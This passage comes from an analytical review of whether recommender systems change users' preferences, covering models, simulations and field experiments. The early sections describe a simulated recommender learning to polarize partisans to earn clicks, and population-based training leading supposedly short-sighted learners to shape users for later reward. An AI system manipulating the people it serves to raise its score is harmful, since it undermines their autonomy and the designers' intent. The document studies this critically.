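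Showing right-wing items to a left-wing user for a quarter of the session makes little sense except as a way to change that user, so it provides evidence that a feed full of extreme videos cannot. Kasirzadeh and Evans reasonably take the treatment of the centrist as a sign that the recommender had learned where its influence worked. But they had decided in advance where it would work, since their rule polarizes partisans and leaves centrists unchanged. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find a way to gain by changing users if there is a simple enough one, but it cannot show whether there is one with real users.

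Under this rule, the recommender also only gains from polarization, because polarized users click more on their own side's items and no less on anything else. No simulated user gets annoyed by a run of hostile articles and closes the app. Russell's argument was about predictability, but the simulated partisans are worth more to the recommender mainly because they click more.

Kasirzadeh and Evans were more worried by a comparison with a cruder recommender, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had the best record. It earned about as many clicks, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing policy. They conclude that a system may tamper with users even when a safer policy would do about as well. But the cruder recommender's ten random picks include about three from the opposing side, and those polarize partisans too, so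 some of its clicks may come from the same effect.

### Learners that were supposed to be short-sighted

In the simulation, the recommender's objective explicitly included future clicks. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learner meant to ignore the future could still learn to give up immediate reward for later reward. They suspected that *population-based training*, a method for tuning a learning algorithm, could cause this. The method trains many copies of a model side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the speed of learning.

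They first built two tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round, and so easier to predict. In the other, the learner repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earns it an extra half point immediately but lowers its reward in the next round by a full point, so a learner trained only on its immediate reward should always defect. A learner passes either test if it does not sacrifice present performance for future gain.

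Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. With population-based training and large populations, learners often failed. Each copy still learned only from its immediate reward, but a copy that kept cooperating scored 0 a round, while one that kept defecting scored −0.5, so the method made more copies of the cooperators. Failures were more common when the method compared the copies more often. Q-learning sometimes failed even without population-based training. When set to ignore all future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, because it did not separate the effect of its current choice from the effect of the similar choice it had made just before.

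Krueger and colleagues then tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner invested in the future, the next learner got the benefits. This reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners compared at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

In their third experiment, Krueger and colleagues built a toy news service. A small neural network decides which type of article to put at the top for each reader, and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. When a reader sees an article at the top, readers of that type become more interested in its topic. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. Because these effects are built into the environment, the recommender changes both its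 readers' interests and its readership under any training method. Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether population-based training would make the changes larger.

Over 20 trials, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the readership often narrowed to a single type. Faster learning could explain part of this, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training above 60% accuracy but smaller ones below it, which suggests that only fairly capable systems benefit from changing their readers. The results held only when the reader types started out about equally common and the readership changed faster than individual interests did.

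Context swapping did not work well in the news service, so a remedy that passes a simple test may fail in a setting only slightly closer to a real platform. The experiments also mean that a company could start changing its users more without anyone deciding to, by adopting a better tuning method while keeping the same target and data.

### Tests on real platforms

These results come from equations and simulated users. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that tested whether a recommender in a deployed or realistic system had learned to raise its score by changing what its users want. Carroll and colleagues had also called it an open question whether real systems discover harmful long-term strategies of this kind.

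Platforms have used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a version that YouTube tried on live traffic, where it changed watch time by less than 1%. A small gain is compatible with a little user tampering or with none, and the two can't be distinguished by watch time alone. The survey also explains that such a system trains on records from an earlier recommender, so it can evaluate a video only if that recommender had some chance of showing it. A strategy that depends on unusual recommendations may never appear in the records, in which case the incentive to tamper with users would be present but hidden.

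The closest recent field study is Luo and Yao's *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026). A short-video platform ran a campaign that promoted certain content to reduce late-night engagement. Instead, late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo and Yao argue that the campaign revealed strong demand for the promoted content, which the recommender had not detected from routine behavior, and that the recommender then updated its policy to serve that demand. If they are right, the recommender discovered existing tastes rather than creating new ones. The study shows that a brief change in what people see can have a lasting effect on a real recommender, but it does not test whether the recommender gains by changing its users.

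Other recent work addresses related problems. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train software that acts as a TikTok user, liking videos to steer the feed toward a chosen topic. This reveals what TikTok will serve to an account, but the account has no preferences to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, which would be useful if the incentive turned out to matter in practice.

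A direct test would be difficult but possible. A platform could randomly assign some users to a long-horizon recommender and others to a myopic one for several months, then show both groups the same items in the same order and compare how the users ranked them. A difference would show that the two systems had affected people differently. To show that the long-horizon system had learned to exploit this effect, researchers would also need to find recommendations that reduced its immediate reward, like the right-wing articles in the simulation, and show that they increased its later reward because the users had changed.

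## How preferences can drift when the system does not plan ahead

A myopic recommender is not rewarded for making people easier to please next month, but it can still change their tastes. What it shows them this week may affect what they want next week. It then uses next week's behavior to estimate what they like and adjusts the feed to match.

### Two topics, week by week

Suppose a man finishes 52% of the cooking videos an app shows him and 48% of the football videos, so he leans toward cooking by 4 percentage points. The app measures this correctly. Ranking tends to magnify small differences, so suppose the feed leans four times as far as he does, with 58% cooking and 42% football. Seeing more cooking makes him a little keener on it. Each week his lean grows by a fraction r of the feed's lean, while a tenth of any departure from his original taste wears off:

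next lean = lean + r × (4 × lean) − 0.1 × (lean − 4)

With r = 0.05, his lean is 4.8 after one week. The app measures him again and raises cooking to just under 60% of the feed, and after the second week his lean is about 5.7. By week 14 the feed is all cooking, so the app no longer gets data about football. His lean keeps growing for a while and levels off at 54, which means he would finish 77% of cooking videos and 23% of football videos.

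The outcome depends heavily on r, the size of his taste response:

| Taste response r | Lean after 10 weeks | Lean after a year | Lean in the long run | Cooking in the feed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 63% |
| 0.02 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 20 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 9.3 | 32.9 | 34 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 53.5 | 54 | 100% |

Cooking fills the feed completely above the turning point of 0.021. Below it, the taste levels off before that happens, because the amount that wears off each week catches up with the amount the feed adds.

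Most of the change comes from measuring him repeatedly. If the app had measured him once and kept the feed at 58% cooking forever, his lean would have stopped at 12, even with r = 0.05. The app gives him the mix that fits its latest measurement and never compares one future with another.

These numbers are invented, and the man never watches anything outside the feed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a fuller loop in which people also choose some items on their own, from those they already know about.

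### When interest runs to an extreme

The rule above is an example of a linear model in Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. They represent a person's interest in an item by a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and first ask what happens if the person keeps seeing that item:

next μ = (1 + k)μ + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. If k is positive, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly −b/k. In the cooking example, k is 4r − 0.1, which is positive when r is above 0.025. For r between 0.021 and 0.025, k is negative, but cooking fills the feed before his interest reaches −b/k.

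Jiang and colleagues then allow for chance and nonlinear responses. They call interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that interest is certain to degenerate if the item keeps appearing and there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising and below which it always has a chance of falling. This condition is very weak, since even a taste that wanders at random meets it. To prove that interest goes to an extreme and stays there, they also assume that each step is limited in size and that interest, once far enough out, keeps moving outward on average.

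They also simulated a user who sees five items at a time from a pool of 100. A recommender that knew the user's interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two that had to learn them. Small random errors made the drift faster still, because they helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew quickest, but larger errors slowed it down. Even random selection caused some drift. The best remedy was a steady supply of new items, so that none had to appear too often. This stopped the drift under random selection and both learning recommenders, but not under recommenders with perfect knowledge.

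Jiang and colleagues conclude that the user's own psychology determines whether interests degenerate, and that a recommender can only speed this up or slow it down. That conclusion depends on their setup. In the cooking example, with r = 0.04, a feed that leans four times as far toward cooking as the man's taste does ends up all cooking, whereas one that leans twice as far settles at 70% cooking. The recommender determines the outcome there because his taste responds to the overall mix of the feed, not to each item separately.

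### Amplification when items resemble each other

In that model, the system learns nothing about one cooking video from a click on another. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that this leaves out the main thing recommenders do, which is to generalize from one item to similar ones. Their model uses *matrix factorization*, a common method that describes each item and each user by a short list of numbers. An item's numbers might measure how much cooking and comedy it contains, and a user's numbers how much she values each. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a score. It converts the score into a predicted chance that she will like the item, with a score of zero meaning 50%, and shows high-scoring items more often.

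Kalimeris and colleagues assume that a user's true chance of liking an item is always somewhat more extreme than the system predicts. Suppose her sensitivity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the system predicts a 60% chance that she will like a video, their formula makes the true chance 76%. When the system raises its estimate to correct the error, the true chance rises above the new estimate too. The gap shrinks as her taste becomes firmer, so for a prediction of 90% the true chance is only 90.2%. For items she is likely to dislike, the true chance is lower than predicted, and both drift downward.

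If the items vary enough, this process has only one *fixed point*, a state in which the system would stop updating its picture of the user. In that state, the system predicts 50% for everything. Every expected update provably moves further away from this point, so any initial lean grows. The proof does not cover how fast it grows, and because the gap shrinks, growth could become very slow.

The drift depends largely on the assumption about users. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that, in the model, the system's estimate directly affects the user's true preference, which may get the causation wrong. For example, if a software bug raised the estimate for boxing videos from 50% to 60%, the formula would give the user a 76% chance of liking them before she had seen one.

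Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. They selected users for whom more than a quarter of the videos in a week contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. For about 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, and they compared this group with a control group of the same size. Over three weeks, the group with reduced scores saw fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

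This result is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the model. If these users had come to want what the feed kept showing them, removing it should have reduced their engagement, at least at first. The increase suggests that the feed had changed more than their tastes had. The experiment did not measure preferences, so it cannot settle the question.

### Drifting toward what is on offer

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) treats a preference as a direction, so a person can turn toward cooking only by turning away from something else. Her *affinity* for an item runs from −1 to 1. After each item, her preference turns toward it if she liked it and away from it if she disliked it. The stronger her reaction, the stronger the pull or push.

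Suppose a user's affinity for a cooking video is only 0.2, the step size in the formula is 0.1, and the feed shows her only similar videos. Her affinity rises to 0.47 after 10 videos, 0.81 after 20 and 0.96 after 30. A recommender can therefore get nearly perfect ratings by finding anything she mildly likes and repeating it. It needs to learn almost nothing else about her, and the ratings won't show whether she started out liking something else far more.

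If the system does this to everyone, people with roughly similar tastes converge on the nearest available item, and the differences between their tastes disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*. It differs from polarization, in which a whole population splits between two poles, because there can be as many end points as there are items.

A related model allows for more exploration. In Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a system learns users' tastes on the false assumption that they are fixed, while users drift toward whatever they see, liked or not. Put football at −1 and cooking at 1, and let y be a user's position between them. With two such items, their equations imply that a user can come to rest only where

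y = tanh(a × y)

where a measures how strongly the system favors the item it thinks the user prefers. (The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1.) If a is 0.5, the only solution is 0, so even a devoted cooking fan ends up in the middle. If a is 2, someone who starts slightly on the cooking side tends to end up at about 0.96, with a feed that is 98% cooking, and someone slightly on the football side ends up at the opposite extreme.

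Exploration prevents the extremes, but it also changes users' preferences. When *a* is zero, the feed is random and everyone's preferences drift to the average of the catalogue. Lankireddy and colleagues also show that at any resting point the system's estimate matches the user's preference exactly, so accurate predictions don't show that users' preferences have stayed the same.

### Different psychology, different drift

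These models make opposite predictions in a basic case. If a feed keeps showing football to a man who dislikes it, he comes to dislike it more under Dean and Morgenstern's rule but to like it more under Lankireddy and colleagues' rule. Curmei and colleagues argue that modelers should start with effects psychologists have found in experiments, and they write equations for three of them.

*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one model of this effect, the user's preference moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each item shown, whether or not she liked it. If the recommender always picks the top-scoring item, her preference converges on one item that the feed repeats.

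*Operant conditioning* strengthens behavior that brings rewards and weakens behavior that brings unpleasant results. Curmei and colleagues assume that a preference moves toward an item that turned out better than expected and away from one that turned out worse, with expectations based on recent ratings. Under this assumption, the same recommender makes the user's preferences rise and fall in cycles. The user enjoys an item, the system repeats it, and she likes it more each time until her expectations catch up. Then a slight disappointment starts a decline, and the system keeps showing her the item until she is bored with everything. Eventually her expectations fall far enough for something new to exceed them, and the cycle starts again. Curmei and colleagues found no record of such cycles in the psychological literature, and say this may point to a weakness in their equation.

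*Hedonic adaptation* is a return to one's usual level of happiness after a change. In the model, it is a steady pull back to a baseline preference, regardless of what the feed shows. By itself, it would undo any drift.

The cooking example combined two of these effects, since the feed pulled the man's taste along while a tenth of the change wore off each week. Above the turning point of r = 0.021, the pull outweighed the wearing off until cooking filled the feed. Whether a real feed would pass such a point depends on how strong each effect is in real people, which none of these models measures.

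Curmei and colleagues, whose three models all keep preferences within limits, criticize Jiang and colleagues for predicting unlimited interest. This criticism is only partly fair, because Jiang and colleagues show that their results also hold on a scale with end points, where a degenerate interest approaches one end. But Curmei and colleagues also doubt that people come to watch a single kind of content almost all the time, and changing the scale doesn't address that doubt.

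Drift can also happen without any narrowing. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's preferences have just been moving. It did worse than a standard method when users' tastes were fixed, but beat it on both engagement and variety when mere exposure changed their tastes, because it led them through the whole range of items. Someone who checked only those two measures would prefer the system that was deliberately changing its users.

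Variety can also rise for each person while falling across the group. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) simulated recommenders that repeatedly retrained on purchases, starting from Amazon data. The simulated shoppers individually bought a wider range of products over time, but total demand concentrated on a few popular ones. With some recommenders, shoppers' purchases also became more alike.

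### Users who resist

So far the users have accepted whatever the feed gave them. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies people who notice that they are drifting and respond by clicking less. Each person has an opinion between −1 and 1, which may stand for a political view or a taste in films. Her next opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' opinions and, if she clicks, the recommendation. A *reactive user* sets a limit on how far she is willing to drift, and each time she finds herself beyond it, she cuts her chance of clicking by a fixed proportion.

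One of their simulations gives a weight of 0.4 to a person's original opinion, 0.1 to friends' opinions and 0.5 to the recommendation. With these weights, if everyone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends content at 1, people who always click end up at about 0.11. A reactive user among them ends up at about −0.78. The platform no longer affects her directly, but the influence of her friends, who still click, keeps her from returning to −1.

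She gives up a lot by doing this. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if clicking every time would push her past her limit, her chance of clicking falls to zero in the long run. Under their rule, it cannot rise again, even if the recommendations improve. They find the strategy worthwhile for someone who cares enough about keeping her opinion relative to enjoying the content. She must also remember where she started and notice how far she has moved, which is harder with a gradual change in taste than with a number on a scale.

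### Should preferences stay where they were?

The reactive user protects her original opinion by giving up the service. Dean and Morgenstern propose that the recommender protect it instead, by aiming for *stationary preferences*. They score the system at each step on how closely the user's current preference matches her initial one, rather than on affinity.

Always showing the item closest to a user's initial preference does not keep her preference in place, because she drifts toward that item. They recommend choosing at random from a carefully weighted mix. If a viewer likes cooking and travel equally and every video contains some of both, the system can alternate at random between videos with more cooking and videos with more travel, so that their effects on her preference roughly cancel. They prove that this keeps her preference close to where it began if the catalogue has suitable items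 and she becomes less impressionable over time. The system also has to know her initial preference, which it can sometimes work out from her reactions. They leave the case of noisy reactions to future work.

This goal prevents a recommender from shifting people's tastes toward whatever it stocks, and nobody at the company has to decide which tastes are better. It also requires more than stability, because preferences can be stable and still differ from the ones a user started with, as when Dean and Morgenstern's viewer ends up wanting only one kind of cooking video.

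However, people often have good reasons to change. They learn new skills, have children, or get to know a kind of music that made no sense to them at first. The gossip viewer wants to lose some of her taste for gossip. Suppose the system measured her preferences in January, and by June she had lost interest because of a book she read. If the system were scored on stationarity, it would score higher by reviving the old taste. It would then have an incentive to shift her preferences, even though its designers chose the target to prevent that. Dean and Morgenstern's proofs do not cover this case, because only recommendations change preferences in their model.

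*Lock-in* means holding a user to the preferences she had when the system measured them. It gives special authority to her preferences on that date, even though an earlier feed may already have strongly influenced them.

A defender of using initial preferences as the target could instead aim to prevent only the changes the recommender causes, leaving people free to change for their own reasons. That goal is more attractive, but it requires an estimate of how the user would have changed without the system, and her initial preference is a poor substitute for that estimate. The goal would also penalize a feed for introducing someone to astronomy lectures she came to love.

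Stationarity is easier to defend as a target when the user asks for it. Someone who has just given up gambling may want a feed that doesn't change her tastes for a year. For most users, it makes more sense to treat drift as a warning sign. If a myopic system's users are changing quickly in a direction none of them chose, the company has a reason to find out why.

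## Whether recommendations change what people choose and believe

The obvious way to measure how strongly people respond to a feed is an *A/B test*, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of its feed, leaves the rest on the old one and compares the groups. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups comes from the feed and not from the kind of person who would have chosen it.

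Over two months, users of the new feed may come to want different things, while the system gets better at choosing videos for them as it collects data on how they respond. Either change can raise viewing, and an ordinary A/B test measures only their combined effect.

### Separating the user from the personalization

Companies have a standard design for measuring how users change, called *cookie-cookie-day* after the browser cookies that identify users. One group gets a new feed for two months. Each day, the company also gives the feed to a random sample of people who have not used it. On day 60, both the long-term group and that day's sample have the new feed, so a difference in their viewing should show the effect of two months of use.

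*Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (2023) shows that comparing users who have had a new feed for two months with users who have just received it gives a biased result when the feed is personalized. The system chooses videos for the first group using two months of their responses to the new feed, but it has no such data on the second group, so the two groups see different videos even though they have the same software.

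The paper's remedy is to intervene in the personalization itself, so that what users have experienced and what the system has learned about them can vary separately. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a platform saves everyone's profile before a test begins. Two months later, it gives everyone the new feed for one evening and records how long they watch:

| Feed used for the past two months | Profile used that evening | Minutes watched |
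|---|---|---|
| Old | Saved before the test | 60 |
| New | Saved before the test | 63 |
| New | Current | 70 |

The first two groups differ only in what they have been using, so the 3-minute difference between them comes from how two months of the new feed changed people. The last two groups have had the same experience, so the other 7 minutes come from what the system learned. Without the middle group, the platform could measure only the total of 10 minutes.

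Even the 3 minutes may not reflect a change in preferences, since users may have formed a habit or discovered a taste they already had. Only a platform can swap profiles like this, and none of the field experiments below did so, although one kept part of the personalization fixed.

### Podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) analyzes a two-week experiment from April and May 2019. The 852,937 participants were paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. All saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try" on the app's home screen. For about half, a model chose the ten based mainly on the person's music listening. The rest saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country. Spotify fixed both lists in advance, so the results cannot be explained by the shelf's recommendations becoming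 better targeted during the experiment.

People with personalized lists played 28.9% more podcasts. They also played 10.47% more from parts of the app the experiment had not changed, such as search and the user's own library. Personalizing the lists on the home screen cannot directly explain this second increase, and Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may have affected what people wanted.

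The increase in listening looks more like newcomers finding something they enjoy than like listeners acquiring a stronger taste. All of it came from people who would otherwise have played no podcasts, while those who would have listened anyway played very slightly fewer. Listening outside the home screen also included cases where someone followed a podcast from the shelf and then played the next episode from their library.

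The effects shrank quickly after the two weeks, and some disappeared. That counts against a lasting change in taste, at least from such brief exposure. (The comparison is not perfect, because the number of podcasts on the home screen varied a good deal in the following months.)

### How a recommendation sells a film

A recommendation puts an item in front of someone and also suggests that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects in a six-month experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. Their main analysis covers 1,006 users in 2021. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from the first set. It presented films from the second set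 only in surveys, which showed the poster and asked what rating the user expected to give. It neither recommended films from the third set nor asked about them.

Users watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor included in a survey. Including a film in a survey raised this rate by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the rate by 1.8 points. Bringing a film to someone's attention therefore accounts for about a ninth of the effect of a recommendation.

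The rest seems to work largely through beliefs. If a user was unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved the rating they expected to give toward the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the film's information page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. People were more likely to watch films they expected to like and felt sure about.

Since the experiment compares films within each person's list, differences between users cannot explain the result. But the same design could easily miss a preference shift. If six months of recommendations had given someone a taste for westerns, they would have wanted to watch the westerns in all three sets, and comparing the sets would not have revealed the new taste. The experiment explains how a recommendation gets someone to watch a film, but it doesn't establish whether a recommender changes their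 taste in films.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of Netflix's viewing depends on its recommendations. They fitted a statistical model to the viewing of two million users in the United States and checked part of it against a randomized experiment. According to the model, recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12%, and recommending titles at random would cut it by 16%.

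They also find that a viewer to whom Netflix recommends a title is much more likely to watch it than an average viewer who doesn't get that recommendation. About 51% of the gap exists because Netflix picks people who were already more inclined to watch, and 42% because a recommendation has more effect on the people Netflix picks. The other 7% is the effect that the recommendation would have on an average viewer. On these figures, recommendations change viewing mainly by reaching people who are more easily persuaded.

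However, the model infers people's tastes from what they have watched. If last year's recommendations gave someone a taste for crime dramas, the model includes that taste among the reasons this year's recommendations succeeded. It can measure what recommendations add to current tastes, but not how much earlier recommendations shaped those tastes.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

In an experiment by Luo and Yao, a campaign against late-night viewing increased it. The result shows how hard it is to interpret a lasting change when the recommender system keeps learning. A large Chinese short-video platform had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one clip.

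Luo and Yao followed 100,000 users from this group and 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The first group's average late-night use rose 14.75% during the campaign and was still up 3.6% eight weeks later. The boost had ended by then, so extra copies of the celebrity clips in the feed cannot explain the later difference. Either the viewers had changed or the system had learned something about them.

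Luo and Yao favor the second explanation. After the campaign, the feeds contained more videos from categories popular with people who watch celebrity content, including games and anime. Livestream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. Viewers also became more likely to play the videos they were shown in almost every category. Luo and Yao argue that this increase should have been concentrated in related categories if the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrities. They conclude that the system had become better at picking videos within each category.

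A change in the viewers could explain that last finding about as well. Someone who has got used to staying up late may be readier to watch anything, and the system would then adapt to what they watch at 3 a.m. Luo and Yao acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that users became more attached to the platform in general. They also report that the share of celebrity content rose most for users who had previously received a moderate amount, about whom the system had most left to learn, but the differences are not statistically significant.

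The effect is puzzlingly large on either account. Luo and Yao's estimates imply that receiving one clip of less than thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people who got it because of the boost. They call the effects unusually large for such a small intervention.

Their explanation is plausible, and the platform could have tested it with a profile swap. After the campaign, it could have served some of the treated viewers recommendations based on profiles saved in April. A return to their old hours would have indicated that the system's learning was responsible, while continued late viewing would have indicated that the viewers themselves had changed.

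### Political opinions on X

Surveys avoid part of this problem, because researchers can ask everyone the same questions whatever their feeds contain. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used surveys in an experiment they ran without X's cooperation. In July 2023 they randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic For You feed or to the Following feed, which then showed posts from followed accounts in chronological order. They paid people to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

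Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The experiment therefore tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

Switching on X's algorithmic feed moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th to the 55th percentile. Among those switched to it, 25.2% found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were less likely to view President Zelensky of Ukraine positively. Their party support and their hostility toward the other side did not measurably change. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer,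 one of the researchers, says the effects are small by the usual conventions but emerged after only seven weeks.

Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. In the group that switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account after the experiment, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the group that switched it on had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been about 60% higher for them than for people who had never switched.

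If so, the algorithm can keep influencing people after they stop using it. This might explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election found no effect on political attitudes from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Its participants may already have been following the accounts that influenced them.

Nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that its effects persist by combining results from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who had kept the default. Adjusting for age, education and other measured differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured difference, such as a desire for control, could contribute to the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching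 it off. The effects of switching it on also come from a fairly small group of about 1,200 people and appear mostly among Republicans and independents.

This experiment comes closest to testing for a preference shift as defined earlier, because everyone ranked the same list of policy areas. Differences in the options therefore cannot explain differences in the answers, and random assignment makes a different mix of people an unlikely explanation. Changed beliefs are still a good explanation, since the algorithmic feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed. Someone who reads about crime every day may conclude that crime is rising and rank it higher, while caring about safety exactly as much as before.

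It is also unclear whether the algorithm has a lasting effect on people themselves or only on the information they receive. Their opinions may last because they keep seeing similar posts from the accounts they follow. To test this, researchers could switch the algorithm on for seven weeks, restore everyone's original list of followed accounts, and ask the same questions several months later.

### Evidence of small effects on YouTube

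Claims that recommendations lead people to extreme views have mostly been about YouTube. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots in place of viewers to examine the recommender's own effect. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a large panel of Americans. Most of these histories came from people who watched far-right videos.

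For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One took the top suggestion beside the video, another took a random suggestion from that sidebar, and the third took a random suggestion from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had chosen. The difference was small for people who watched centrist content and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. In another test, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90.

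This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing the typical viewer in early 2023 toward more extreme videos than they would have picked. It may not apply to the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The bots also packed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers.

Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, calls the study another blow to the idea that algorithms drive political dysfunction. The study's design doesn't support a claim that broad, because it tested recommendations on bots, which have no opinions to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues define a person's preference as the difference between what that person watched and what a bot reached by following recommendations. But YouTube had been recommending videos to the person too, and those recommendations may have shaped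 the preference. Suppose they introduced a man to a far-right channel, and he now looks for its videos himself. Under this method, his viewing would be attributed to his own preference, and the recommender would appear to moderate it.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a video site they built to look like YouTube. They altered its recommendations to imitate filter bubbles, where each video leads to more of the same, and rabbit holes, where each leads to something more extreme. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The altered recommendations changed what people watched, but more partisan recommendations had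 no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes.

Here the recommendations changed what people watched without measurably changing their opinions, so it is a mistake to treat a change in viewing as a sign of a change of mind. The result also makes it hard to believe that an evening of partisan recommendations typically radicalizes people.

It is much weaker evidence about slow change. The cooking viewer whose feed eventually contained only cooking moved by less than one percentage point in his first week, and an experiment that stopped there would probably have found nothing. Still, the possibility of a slow effect is not evidence that one exists. The X experiment suggests that seven weeks can be long enough to detect a small shift in opinion, but it involved a different platform, content and questions, so the length of exposure may not explain why the two results differ.

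### Behavior, preferences and profit

Randomized experiments on several platforms clearly show that feeds change behavior, including behavior outside the feed, such as which accounts people follow and what they play from their own libraries.

The case that feeds change preferences is weaker. It would be surprising if years of selected videos left everyone's tastes unchanged, and the policy rankings on X are consistent with a modest shift in preferences. But none of these experiments held people's beliefs constant, and most did not ask them to rank the same items before and after. Feeds probably change some preferences, but nobody has measured by how much.

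None of the experiments shows that a system changes people *because* it gains by doing so. Spotify's lists were fixed, so the model behind them could not have learned from the results. On the Chinese platform, staff rather than the recommender introduced the reminders. X is the most suggestive case, since switching on the algorithm both increased engagement and shifted opinions. But the average post in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological one, so a myopic system could have produced the same feed, and the same shift in opinion, without gaining from the shift.

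## Whether ratings and considered judgments shift as well

If a feed partly produces the behavior it is scored on, a company could instead ask people what they want and rank by their answers. That helps only if the feed affects answers less than it affects clicks. A star rating for a show, the price someone would pay for a song, a satisfaction score after a month of use and a considered view of how to spend one's evenings may each change for different reasons, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

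### Ratings that follow a prediction

Some services show users a predicted rating, such as "we think you would give this 4.5 stars", before they rate an item. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People were highly consistent when they saw no prediction. When they saw a false prediction, one star above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it.

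Those participants were recalling films they had seen before the study, and a vague memory may be easy to influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested people who had just watched something for the first time (*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*). In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of five. Most also saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The control group, which saw no prediction, gave the episode an average of 3.22.

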